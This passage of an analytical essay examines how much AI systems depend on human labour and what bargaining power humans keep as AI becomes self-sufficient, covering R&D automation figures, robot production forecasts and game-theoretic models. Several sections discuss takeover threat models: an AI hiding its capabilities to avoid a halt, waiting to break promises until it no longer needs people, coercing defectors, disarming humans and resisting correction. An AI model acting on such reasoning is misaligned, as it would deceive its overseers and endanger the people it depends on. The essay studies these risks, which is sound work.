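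The number of people involved is also fairly small. Two-thirds of $614 million is about $410 million, which would pay about 4,100 contractors for six months if they worked full time at $100 an hour. The real number is probably higher, because many will work part time or earn less, but it would still be a tiny fraction of humanity.

### AI research with less human help

Researchers also use judgement when they choose experiments and interpret the results, and AI is taking over some of this work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, estimates that its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

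"Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work but doesn't yet do any measured area of it entirely alone. Somebody still decides what to ask for and whether the result is good enough, so the 26% figure doesn't mean that Anthropic could do without 26% of its researchers.

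Anthropic also used Claude to measure how automated its own AI research and development is. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude researched how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how automated they were. Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI is risky and that there is no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

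Outside evidence is limited. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, as AP (2026) reported. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that AI had made Anthropic's staff work about 1.55 times as fast, far short of the fourfold gain in the title.

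*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking metrics including the share of a company's research budget spent on capital rather than labour. That would be a useful measure of dependence, because it would show whether the company was replacing researchers or just giving them better tools.

People can remain important for a while because they are the slowest part of the process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If review takes 20% of the time on a project, making everything else instant makes the project only five times faster. Good reviewers are then very valuable, but the company also has more to gain by automating their work.

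Monitoring for dangerous behaviour already relies mostly on machines. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at a time in August, and its systems analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. According to Mint, one monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people.

### What only people can decide

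Much of the judgement that companies buy is a skill. A lawyer who grades a contract knows what will hold up in court, and an AI could learn that too. A musician's choice between living two more years and keeping her hearing is different, because medical knowledge can't settle whether the extra years are worth the loss.

An AI might learn to predict people's choices. Stuart Russell proposes a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences but is uncertain what they are, so it has a reason to ask. That reason weakens as the machine becomes more certain. But even if it could predict every choice people would make, it would still aim to keep them alive if they preferred to live, because its goal is to satisfy their preferences.

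Some goals that sound similar would protect very few people. An AI that wanted high ratings would need only enough people to give the ratings, and would do best with people who were easy to please. An AI that served its owner's preferences might need only its owner. An AI that aimed to satisfy the preferences people had recorded by 2026 might not need anyone alive.

As long as people had money, votes and the power to switch it off, even a misaligned AI would find it useful to know what they wanted, so that it could sell them things, bargain with them or deceive them. But this knowledge would become less useful as people lost their power, which is when they would most need protection.

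### Humans as a source of information

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he argued more broadly that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to preserve humanity, because humans make the universe more interesting. An AI like that might keep people alive even if it didn't care what they wanted.

This argument has some merit. People keep inventing languages, songs and ways of running a country, and an AI couldn't be sure of predicting the next ones from existing records. If it didn't know what it would want to study in a thousand years, it would have a reason not to destroy something it couldn't replace. Keeping people alive would also take a very small share of the energy available to an AI that had already surrounded the Sun with solar collectors.

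But curiosity can be insatiable. The AI could use the land people live on for telescopes or computers, which might teach it more about the universe than people would. People would be safe from such an AI only if they were more interesting than whatever else it could do with their land and energy, just as the cook's meals had to be worth more than her upkeep.

An AI that needed human data wouldn't need eight billion people to supply it. For example, a random sample of 10,000 people would usually show what share of the population prefers tea to coffee to within one percentage point, and asking everyone else would add very little.

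But a small population would lose rare things, as happens in model collapse. If a condition affects one person in a million, about 8,000 people alive today have it, but a random group of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of including one of them. A population of 10,000 also couldn't keep thousands of languages in use or run a world economy. An AI with a broad interest in human societies might therefore keep many millions of people, while one interested only in human biology might need only a few thousand and a stock of frozen cells.

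How those people lived would depend on what the AI wanted to learn. Scientists study both laboratory mice and the giant tortoises of the Galápagos, but they treat the tortoises much better. An AI that wanted to see how people live when nobody interferes might leave them in peace, though it might also refuse to cure their diseases. An AI that wanted to know how people respond to hunger could learn a lot by causing a famine.

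## When AI could maintain itself without human labour

An AI would have to stop needing people to run its power stations before it could keep them merely as research subjects. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) counts an AI as self-sufficient if it could keep running and copying itself after a plague killed every human. She wrote in January 2026 that AI might reach this point within five years, and more likely than not within ten.

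An AI that knew how to maintain a power station could still fail the test and shut down if people had never given it robots to do the work. Cotra expects companies to close such gaps quickly, since AI developers and chip makers would save time and money by automating their own work. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years once AI was capable enough.

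### What the machines would have to make

After the plague, the AIs' most urgent job would be to keep the electricity on and repair whatever broke. To replace worn-out chips, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines. They would also need new buildings, power plants and robots, and the robots would need motors, batteries and chips. The AIs could put off some of this work by making their software more efficient, so that more copies of themselves could run on the same chips, but those savings would run out.

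To maintain itself without people, an AI population would have to make chips at least as fast as they wear out. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says that a sector reaches *adequacy* when machines could produce at least some output in it without people. No major sector has ever reached that point, because even the best combine harvester needs people to run the farm. But an AI population could reach adequacy and still die out. Suppose it runs on 10 million chips, of which 2 million wear out each year, while factories make 5 million new ones. If output fell by 90% when the people died, the factories would make only half a million chips a year and the population would shrink. It would keep growing only if output fell by less than 60%.

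In 1980 a NASA summer study team considered the same problem on the Moon. Its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory that would grow and then build copies of itself from lunar rock. The team saw the central difficulty as achieving *closure*, meaning that the factory can supply all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it needs.

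The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier imagined a machine that copied itself by picking ready-made parts out of a sea of spares. The NASA team pointed out that such copying becomes trivial if the parts are complicated enough. A robot could "reproduce" just by putting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. A factory where robots assemble robots from bought-in motors and chips does more of the work itself, but it still relies on everybody who makes the motors and chips.

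One way to measure closure is the share of its own parts, by weight, that a system can make. If the lunar factory made 99% of its parts, each 100-ton copy would need one ton from Earth. Ten doublings would produce 1,023 new factories and use 1,023 tons of imports. If the shipments stopped with 50 tons in store, the factories could build only 50 more copies. A later paper, *Are self replicating machines feasible*, argues that closure has to be close to 100% for energy and information as well as matter, and that the factory must also make every tool it uses to make the parts. An AI population on Earth could have 99% closure and still depend completely on people if the missing 1% included its chips.

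### Bodies, repairs and know-how

Timothy B. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of never arriving. His median estimate is 50 years. In a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, he and Cotra disagree mostly about how close today's robots are to what an AI population would need.

Lee's view comes partly from reporting on robots that spread more slowly than he expected. Six years earlier he had visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots delivered lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human support and thin profits held them back. Lunch deliveries may be a poor guide to chip factories, though. Clara Collier, who interviewed the two of them, suggested the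 financial reasons to automate a chip factory are much stronger.

Lee also thinks that robots' bodies aren't good enough. Dancing is fairly easy for them, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, which people judge using the many touch sensors in their hands. Collier mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have sensors that could record what a skilled hand feels, so robots lack the data to learn from. Others reply that robots could use different senses, as self-driving cars use radar and lidar to make up for cameras that see less well than eyes.

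Cotra thinks the bigger problem is robots' brains. Binder (2026) agrees in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, pointing out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that amputees have farmed and welded with a hook made of two rigid fingers that can't feel anything. This is good evidence that a crude hand can do a lot under skilled control, but weaker evidence that such hands could do everything cheaply, since Binder says remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present.

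Companies that sell robot hands say the hands are improving. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* reports that a spin-off of AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoid robots, has produced more than 15,000 dexterous hands and now offers one that can sense touch over its whole surface. Better hands might not be essential, though. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

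But the robots also have to last. A human body can work for 10 to 30 years and heals after a cut, while Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because its elbow motor wears out. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. It would save $5,040 a week. A robot that broke down every week would still be worth using if a new motor cost $200 and another robot could fit it in an hour. If the owner had to buy a new robot each time, they would lose nearly $25,000 on each one.

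AgiBot doesn't claim to have solved this. It told Global Times that building a prototype, designing a robot for mass production and maintaining robots over the long term were entirely separate challenges (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

Lee's other main doubt concerns *tacit knowledge*, which is what experienced workers know but have never written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong.

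Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that AI will also get better at learning new tasks by trial and error. In her plague test, the training would matter more than the trial and error. If chips last five to seven years, as AI Impacts estimates, AIs that took decades to relearn chip-making would lose their hardware long before they finished, so they would have to learn most of it while the experts were still alive.

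Toyota has begun to collect knowledge of this kind. According to Ekonomim's *Dünya devinin fabrikalarında 400 bin robot insanlarla birlikte çalışacak*, workers on some production lines wear devices modelled on the fingers of a robot called ELEY and repeat a task until the robot can do it. ELEY practised folding a T-shirt 1,500 times in two weeks, after which it made almost no mistakes. But Toyota has about 18,000 master craftsmen, and some of what they know must concern faults that turn up once in a career, which nobody can demonstrate 1,500 times.

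Some knowledge may be too obscure for anyone to train an AI on it. Collier pointed out that a chip depends on many suppliers further up the chain, who have less reason to train an AI on their specific work. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do these jobs, much as language models learned coding, conversation and history at around the same time by training on a very wide range of text. She also expects AI research to be automated before AI production, which would improve the robots' training. If she is wrong about even one essential supplier, AI would still depend on human labour.

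### Counting the robots

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Steady doubling gives a similar answer. If factories make 10,000 robots in year 1 and double their output every year, the total they have made by the end of year n is

10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

This passes 100 million in year 14 and 1 billion in year 17. If robots wear out, both dates come later, as the table shows.

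| How long a robot lasts | 100 million in working order | 1 billion in working order | Output needed just to maintain 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forever | Year 14 | Year 17 | None |
| 5 years | Year 14 | Year 17 | 20 million a year |
| 1 year | Year 15 | Year 18 | 100 million a year |
| 1 month | Year 18 | Year 22 | 1.2 billion a year |
| 1 week | Year 20 | Year 24 | 5.2 billion a year |

Short-lived robots would spend most of their effort replacing themselves, as the last column shows. If each robot broke down before it had done enough work to build another, the population would shrink as soon as people stopped helping. This problem is easy to miss while output keeps doubling, because even robots that last a week would delay the first 100 million robots by only six years.

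Companies already make more than 10,000 humanoid robots a year, but estimates of the total vary. For 2025, the research firm IDC counted about 18,000 (CGTN, 2026), while its competitor Omdia counted about 13,000 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). In *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026 and expected over 50,000 for the whole year. The head of a Chinese industry body claimed that China alone had shipped more than 40,000 in those six months, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026).

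Starting from 50,000 in 2026, yearly doubling would produce a total of 100 million robots during 2036, close to the end of Cotra's ten years, and 1 billion during 2040. But forecasters expect slower growth than that. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives projections of 60,000 for 2026 and 500,000 for 2030, which works out at about 70% a year. At that rate the total wouldn't reach 100 million until 2039. (IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) also expects shipments of a little over half a million in 2030.)

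Most of these robots don't do anything that an AI population would need. By Counterpoint's figures, more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Only 13%, or about 2,900 robots, went into manufacturing. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that one group of theme parks was due to have about 1,000 AgiBot robots by the end of the year, while robots in factories and warehouses were still mostly being tested.

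This is why the doubling calculation can't settle the argument. Cotra's date is achievable if theme-park robots count as the start of the trend, but Lee could accept the same arithmetic and say that the trend hasn't started yet.

### Growth without humanoids

Robots don't need to look like people, and most won't. La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026) reports that Toyota may need about 400,000 robots from 2028, but most would be conventional industrial machines. Lee expects this pattern to continue. A robot bolted to the floor does 95% to 99% of a job more cheaply than a humanoid could, while a person brings it parts and repairs it.

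Binder argues that the work left to humans would hardly slow growth. If machines did 19 tasks out of every 20, the people freed from those 19 could all do the last one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. He thinks somebody would probably have automated the last task by then. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that growth would be slow. But it doesn't help with the plague test, because an economy 20 times as large would still stop if nobody was left to do the last task.

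Binder estimated how fast a fully automated economy could grow from *input-output tables*, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the ore and electricity that go into aluminium. He took the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and replaced the human workers with robots and chips. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, partly because extra factories would have no one to staff them. An economy that could build its own workers could reinvest far more, and Binder finds that its output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. It would make little difference if the robots and chips cost ten times as much, because they are a small part of total output.

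Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group, reached a similar figure in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expected AI to raise output first by directing human workers, then through robot factories that could replicate about once a year, and eventually through nanotechnology.

Growth would be slower at first. If AI that could do all human cognitive work arrived today, Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two years to double again. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. These estimates assume that AI can do every job in the chain, so they are more informative about what would happen after self-sufficiency than about when it would come. Tables with 402 industries also can't show whether there is some small but essential part that no automated producer makes.

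Cotra can also imagine a superintelligence directing people and robots in laboratory research until it had developed tiny, partly biological machines that copied themselves. These machines might use abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen, and could make mines and chip factories unnecessary. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it might take decades. He compares the human body to a bird. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near building one that can land on a branch and uses as little energy. Bacteria show that self-copying machines of this size are possible, but neither they nor production figures for humanoid robots show how quickly anyone could design a useful one.

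### Thousands of people or tens of millions

Lee expects that a society in which people with cameras and earpieces carry out an AI's decisions will become possible a decade or more before AI is self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI population, and she thinks it plausible that millions of robots could reduce the number of people needed to thousands. Lee thinks AI would still need millions of people, and perhaps tens of millions.

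Geography is a large part of his reason. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1% of the work that its robots can't do, that person has to be in Chile. Other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. Suppose there are 100,000 such places, each of which needs someone on hand at all hours. A week has 168 hours, so if people work 40-hour weeks, each place needs 4.2 people. The total is 420,000 people, even if they spend most of the day waiting.

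Cotra's own guess also makes it look difficult to get by with only thousands of people. If 30 million are needed today and machines take over 99% of the work, 300,000 would still be needed. Getting down to 3,000 would require machines to do 99.99% of the work, and the number would rise again if the AI population grew.

Remote control could reduce the number of people needed. If robots had good hands but sometimes couldn't work out what to do, one person at a screen could help a machine in Chile in the morning and another in Taiwan in the afternoon. If the robots' hands weren't good enough, someone would still have to travel to the mine. The debate over whether robots are limited more by their bodies or their brains therefore matters for this milestone too.

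The number of people an AI still needed would matter if it tried to take over, because it would need them on its side. Cotra notes that once it needed only thousands or hundreds, it might be able to coerce enough people or find enough willing defectors. It would struggle to coerce tens of millions of people spread across the world, especially in secret.

### What the next three years could show

Lee calls humanoid robots a "canary in the coal mine" and says that a rapid rise in their numbers would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. Cotra would forecast a later date for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated. The table lists more specific signs based on their answers and the production figures.

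| By the end of 2029 | Favours Cotra | Favours Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid production | Doubles every year from 50,000, reaching about 400,000 in 2029 | Levels off once theme parks and laboratories have enough |
| Work in factories | Hyundai's humanoids, due in its American operations from 2028, do a growing range of jobs | Companies mostly buy conventional robots and keep people beside them |
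| Hands | The same hand can do many jobs, including ones it hasn't practised | Each new job takes weeks of demonstrations |
| Repairs | Robots work for months between repairs and fix one another | Technicians remain busy and repairs eat up the savings |
| Chips and power | The number of people needed on site keeps falling at every step | The number falls quickly at first, then gets stuck above zero |

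The last row is the closest to Cotra's test and the hardest to fill in. She wants someone to map the whole chain, from mines to data centres, and track how many people it still needs. Such a map would also provide a definite measure for the checkpoints that Richards and colleagues propose. It would have to cover suppliers too, because a chip factory that ran for a month with nobody inside might still be using up spare parts that people had made.

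## What humans could bargain for as AI needs them less

An AI population has a strong reason to pay people if it would lose half its output without them, but very little if it would lose only a hundredth. Mohseni models this as a bargain between the human and AI populations and works out when the bargain would leave people worse off than they were before AI.

The two sides divide one unit of resources, which stands for all the land, energy and materials. Humans get a share x, and their payoff is

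u(x) = 1 − e^(−sx)

Here s is human productivity, or how much benefit people can get from a given amount of resources. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so the baseline is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.63. AI raises s, perhaps through better crops and medicines. If s is 5, people need a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. In general, they need a share of 1/s.

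The AI gets the rest, and what it does with its share depends on three numbers:

- *Capability* (κ) is how much the AI achieves with each unit of resources.
- *Independence* (θ) is the fraction of that output it could still produce without human help. It is 0 for an AI that needs people for everything and 1 for one that needs them for nothing.
- *Alignment* (α) is the weight the AI gives to the human payoff. The remaining weight, 1 − α, goes to its own goal.

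People also need a minimum share to keep supplying labour and running institutions. If bargaining fails, the AI keeps all the resources and produces θκ on its own, while humans get their old baseline minus whatever they lose in a fight or because the AI outbids them for land and power.

### When trade would be enough

Suppose the AI gives people no weight at all. With their help it produces κ(1 − x), and without them it produces κθ, so it will agree to a human share only if that share is below 1 − θ. People need more than 1/s. Both conditions can hold only if

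θ < 1 − 1/s

When s is 5, independence has to stay below 0.8 if people's upkeep takes less than a fifth of the resources. If upkeep took three-tenths, the limit would be 0.7.

An AI with a capability of 100 and an independence of 0.5 would produce 50 alone. If it gave people a fifth of the resources, it would produce 80, so it would have much to gain from a deal. If its independence rose to 0.9, it would produce 90 alone and would give people a tenth of the resources at most. A tenth would leave people at 62% of their pre-AI baseline.

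A more capable AI produces more both with people and without them, so capability cancels out of the condition. A mediocre AI that ran its own mines could therefore be a worse partner for people than a brilliant AI that couldn't run mines without them.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that this condition holds. It implies only that people add something to what the AI produces, so θ is below 1. To keep their baseline, people must add more than the share they need, just as the cook had to produce more than the AI could make from her upkeep. Competition between AIs might raise the human share, but no AI would bid more than 1 − θ.

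### Why a strong bargainer could push people lower

Two sides won't necessarily settle on a particular deal just because it suits them both. Mohseni uses a standard solution from bargaining theory, in which the two sides choose the split that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point (what each would get without a deal). The solution weights each side's gain by that side's bargaining power, which includes advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to make credible threats.

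The table applies this to an AI with an independence of 0.5. Human productivity is 5, upkeep takes 5% of the resources, and people would lose half their baseline if bargaining failed.

| AI's share of the bargaining power | Human share of resources | Human payoff compared with the pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 111% |
| 80% | 15% | 83% |
| Almost 100% | 8% | 50% |

If the AI gave people a fifth of the resources, they could keep their baseline in all three cases and the AI would still be better off. But the AI doesn't have to offer that much, because people who would otherwise fall to 50% will accept any deal that leaves them above it.

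In the model, even an AI that could produce nothing without people could push them down to 50%. This is hard to believe, because an AI that would stop running without its technicians could hardly keep occupying half the world's farmland. The result is more plausible partway through the transition, when AI can already take land and power from people but still gains a lot from their work.

Mohseni works through one such transition, in which people need a third of the resources to maintain their baseline. A deal that suits both sides is possible until the AI's independence reaches about 0.67. But the deal they reach leaves people below their baseline once independence is only about 0.34, because the AI's bargaining power grows too. The numbers are illustrative and don't predict when this would happen, but the example suggests that people shouldn't wait until AI is self-sufficient to worry about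 the terms.

People also have leverage if they can do damage. Suppose they could destroy 30 units of a self-sufficient AI's output by cutting cables and bombing power stations. If the AI could produce 100 units in total, it would rather give people a fifth of the resources than lose 30% of its output. If it could produce 1,000 units, the same attack would destroy only 3% of its output. It would then give up at most 3% of the resources to prevent the attack, enough for 22% of the baseline. To keep the same leverage, people would need their capacity for damage to grow as fast as the AI's output.

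This kind of peace isn't mutualism, because the AI would do better if there were no people. It also gives the AI a reason to disarm them.

### How much the AI would have to care

Once the AI is fully independent and people can't hurt it, only its alignment can keep them at their baseline. Suppose it also has all the bargaining power. Giving people a little more costs it (1 − α)κ per unit of resources. It gains α times the improvement in the human payoff, which is s/e per unit when people are just at their baseline (e is about 2.72). It will go on giving until they are above the baseline only if

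α > κ/(κ + s/e)

| Capability | Alignment required if s stays at 5 | Alignment required if s grows in step with capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.35 |

In the middle column, the AI finds better and better uses for the land people live on, while people get no better at using it. With each row, the AI gives up more by sparing them, so it has to care more about them to do so. In the right-hand column, people's needs shrink as fast as the AI's abilities grow. By the last row, s is 500 and people need only 0.2% of the resources.

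It isn't clear which column is more accurate. Mohseni argues that people will always need some land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce the amounts only to a limit. But that limit could be far off, since human bodies run on a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The required alignment also stops rising with the AI's capability if its goal can be fully satisfied, because another field is then worth little to it.

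The exact values depend on the units used to measure payoffs. If the human payoff ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, an AI with a capability of 10 would need an alignment of 0.35, not 0.84. So 0.98 shouldn't be read as a target that engineers could test for. But whatever the payoff units, the required alignment approaches 1 if the AI's gain from another unit of resources keeps growing compared with people's gain.

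Better bargaining wouldn't help people much at this stage. Mohseni also calculates the lowest alignment that could work under any division of bargaining power, which is 0.97 for a capability of 100.

An AI might also care about something that only resembles human welfare, such as how satisfied people say they are. Suppose half of its concern for people is for their real payoff and the other half is for a number that never changes. If its alignment appears to be 0.9, it will bargain as though its alignment were 0.82, just below the 0.84 that an AI with a capability of 10 would need.

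People may also want more than resources. Barnett's point that an AI with no need for people has less reason to harm them works best if people are easy to satisfy. Mohseni agrees with him about people who care only about consumption. But if people also want to be able to correct the AI, even an AI with a satiable goal faces the risk that a correction might change that goal. The more effective the correction would be, the more the AI has to care about people to accept it.

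### Promises that a growing power can't keep

People could try to settle the terms early, while AI still needed them. An AI might sincerely offer to leave people a fifth of the world's resources forever, but ten years later, when it needed them less, it would have much less reason to keep the deal.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) showed how this problem can start a war that neither country wants. Suppose humans and an AI divide one unit of resources every year. The AI would have a 30% chance of winning a war today, but an 80% chance from next year onwards. Each side loses one unit by fighting, and the winner gets all the resources from then on. Both sides value each year at 90% of the year before, so all resources from this year onwards are worth 10 units.

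| What happens | Worth to humans | Worth to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack now | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Peace, with humans taking everything this year and the AI setting the terms afterwards | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| A permanent split of 65% to humans and 35% to the AI | 6.5 | 3.5 |

Both sides prefer the permanent split to a war. But from next year the AI could demand 90% of the resources, and people would accept because fighting would be no better for them by then. People foresee this, so they attack now. Even if the AI gives them everything this year, that can't make up for their smaller share in all the later years.

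In general, with p₁ as the growing side's chance of winning now, p₂ as its chance later, c as the other side's cost of war and δ as the value of next year compared with this year, the declining side attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here the left side is 0.42 and the right side is 0.01, so it isn't a close decision.

Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Nobody in this scenario is mistaken or malicious. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Austria could have done little to enforce the promise once Russia was stronger.

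People might be able to stop building an AI, so they might not need to attack it. In Mohseni's version, they can halt the transition and keep their current deal. They will do that if they expect the next deal to be worse, even when some later deal would have been better for both sides.

He works through an example in which the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100, varying how independent it becomes and how strong a bargainer it is. If the AI has no alignment, people wastefully halt its growth in 65% of these cases. That rises to 86% if its alignment is 0.8, because a fairly well-aligned AI treats people generously while it is weak, so they have more to lose by letting it grow. The waste disappears only when alignment passes about 0.995 and people can safely let the AI keep growing.

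A plan to halt also gives the AI a reason to hide what it can do. Suppose it gains 100 from continuing and loses 10 by hiding. It will hide unless tests would catch it more than 90% of the time. An aligned AI might hide too, perhaps because it expects to do people a lot of good if they let it continue. Mohseni concludes that hiding isn't in itself evidence of bad intentions, and that people shouldn't decide whether to halt based on capability alone.

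### An AI that waits

In a commitment problem, the side gaining power has a good reason to be patient. An AI with a 30% chance of winning a conflict with humans today and an 80% chance next year could cooperate, keep its promises and help people build robots, then break the deal when it no longer needed people.

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his coauthors published in 2025, misaligned AI systems work with governments while a robot economy grows, and people are pleased with the results. In 2030, when the AIs no longer need people and find them in the way, they kill almost everybody with biological weapons. The scenario is fiction and doesn't show that an AI would behave like this, but it makes sense that its AIs wait, because killing people earlier would have left nobody to build the robots.

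Waiting is also risky for the AI, because people might halt it or a rival might overtake it. If the AI cared only about winning, it would wait as long as the chance of being stopped was below 62.5%, since 80% of the remaining 37.5% is 30%. Above that, it would do better to fight at once. Making it obvious that a halt is coming could therefore provoke the conflict people are trying to prevent, at least if the AI is already strong enough to have a chance of winning. Halting is safest early on, when the AI could do little to resist.

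### Whether AI and humanity would go to war

Countries with conflicting aims usually avoid war because it destroys things they both want. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein (2026) argues, for three reasons, that humans and AIs would find war harder to avoid if the AIs had roughly as much power as humans and goals that conflicted with human goals.

One reason bargaining might fail is that humans and AI may disagree about who would win a war. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of the resources and leave the rest to the winner. If both sides think their chances are even, each expects to get 40% by fighting, and any split that gives each of them more than that is better than war. But if each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects to get 56%, and no split can satisfy both.

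This has happened between countries. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Fearon points out that Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake, because explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

Goldstein expects worse misunderstandings with AI. There would be no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from, and exam scores don't measure how well a system would fight. Poison gas and germs may not work on computers. He also suspects that many people would refuse to believe an AI could beat them, which would make them very hard to bargain with.

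His next reason is the shift in power, which he thinks could be unusually large and sudden. Some of the things the two sides would most want to bargain over would also change the balance of power between them. An AI that accepted an off switch, for example, would be weaker in every later negotiation. Fearon describes a similar dispute before Finland and the Soviet Union went to war in 1939. Finland refused to give up some tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more.

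Goldstein's last reason is that a war between humans and AIs could be hard to limit. Enemies often limit a war without discussing it, by stopping at a river or sparing each other's cities. That works because each side has something similar to protect. AIs might have no cities or civilians, and their data centres might be in the middle of human cities, so there would be no obvious place to stop.

These are good reasons to think peace would be harder to keep than it is between countries, though Goldstein doesn't estimate how likely a war would be. They apply mostly to a middle period in which both sides could do serious harm. He sets aside AIs that are far stronger than humans, since they would risk little by fighting. Humans and such an AI might agree about who would win and so never fight. But people could still fare badly in that peace, because they would have to accept almost any terms.

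Some of his suggestions, such as measuring AI capabilities better and limiting how fast they grow, would be useful whatever one thinks of the rest. Others are riskier. He suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides have a border to respect. That might help contain a war, but it would also give the AIs a place to build power stations that people couldn't switch off. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's proposal to publish a price list for acts of war. Each human city could be matched with a group of computers, which people would destroy if the AIs destroyed the city. This would work only while people could reach the computers.

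### Rights for AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights without being human. The aim is to protect people, whether or not AIs have any welfare of their own.

*Beyond Control*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about their argument, describes its starting point as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would prefer peace to fighting each other. An AI that owns nothing and that people may delete at any time has little to lose by attacking first. If it could own things and rely on contracts, it would have an income to lose.

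How well this works depends on how much the income is worth to the AI. Suppose an AI earns 1 unit a year from trading with people and values each year at 90% of the one before. Its future trade is worth 10, so it won't give that up for a one-off gain of 6 from seizing their property. If it learns to do most of the work itself, trade might bring in only half a unit a year. Its future trade is then worth 5, so it does better by seizing the property, even though the contracts haven't changed.

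Salib and Goldstein accept a limit of this kind. They set aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans" (quoted in Mohseni).

The proposal makes most sense while people are stronger than the AI, because the AI then has to worry about whether they will keep their word. It might reveal its abilities or hand over a dangerous discovery if it trusted people not to delete it afterwards, and a court that enforced the agreement would make their promise more believable. Once the AI is stronger than the court, the court is less able to make the AI's promises to people believable.

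Property rights for AIs could also speed up the outbidding that worries Smith. An AI allowed to own land could legally buy it from people who need the money. Governments could give AIs the right to sign contracts and hold savings but not to own farmland or power stations. This rule might keep some of the benefits of trade while protecting the resources people need to live, as long as governments could still enforce it.

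### A law that everyone shares

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should worry less about whether AIs share their values and more about whether everyone accepts the same law. According to Mohseni, Hanson thought people could then live on retirement income from what they owned, even if they had no work to sell. The cook with a solar farm is in roughly this position.

Legal protection of human property would be more durable than protection that relies on human labour if AIs needed the law for their own dealings. Many AIs would presumably have contracts and property disputes with one another. An AI might leave a pensioner's shares alone because seizing them would make other AIs doubt that their own property was safe.

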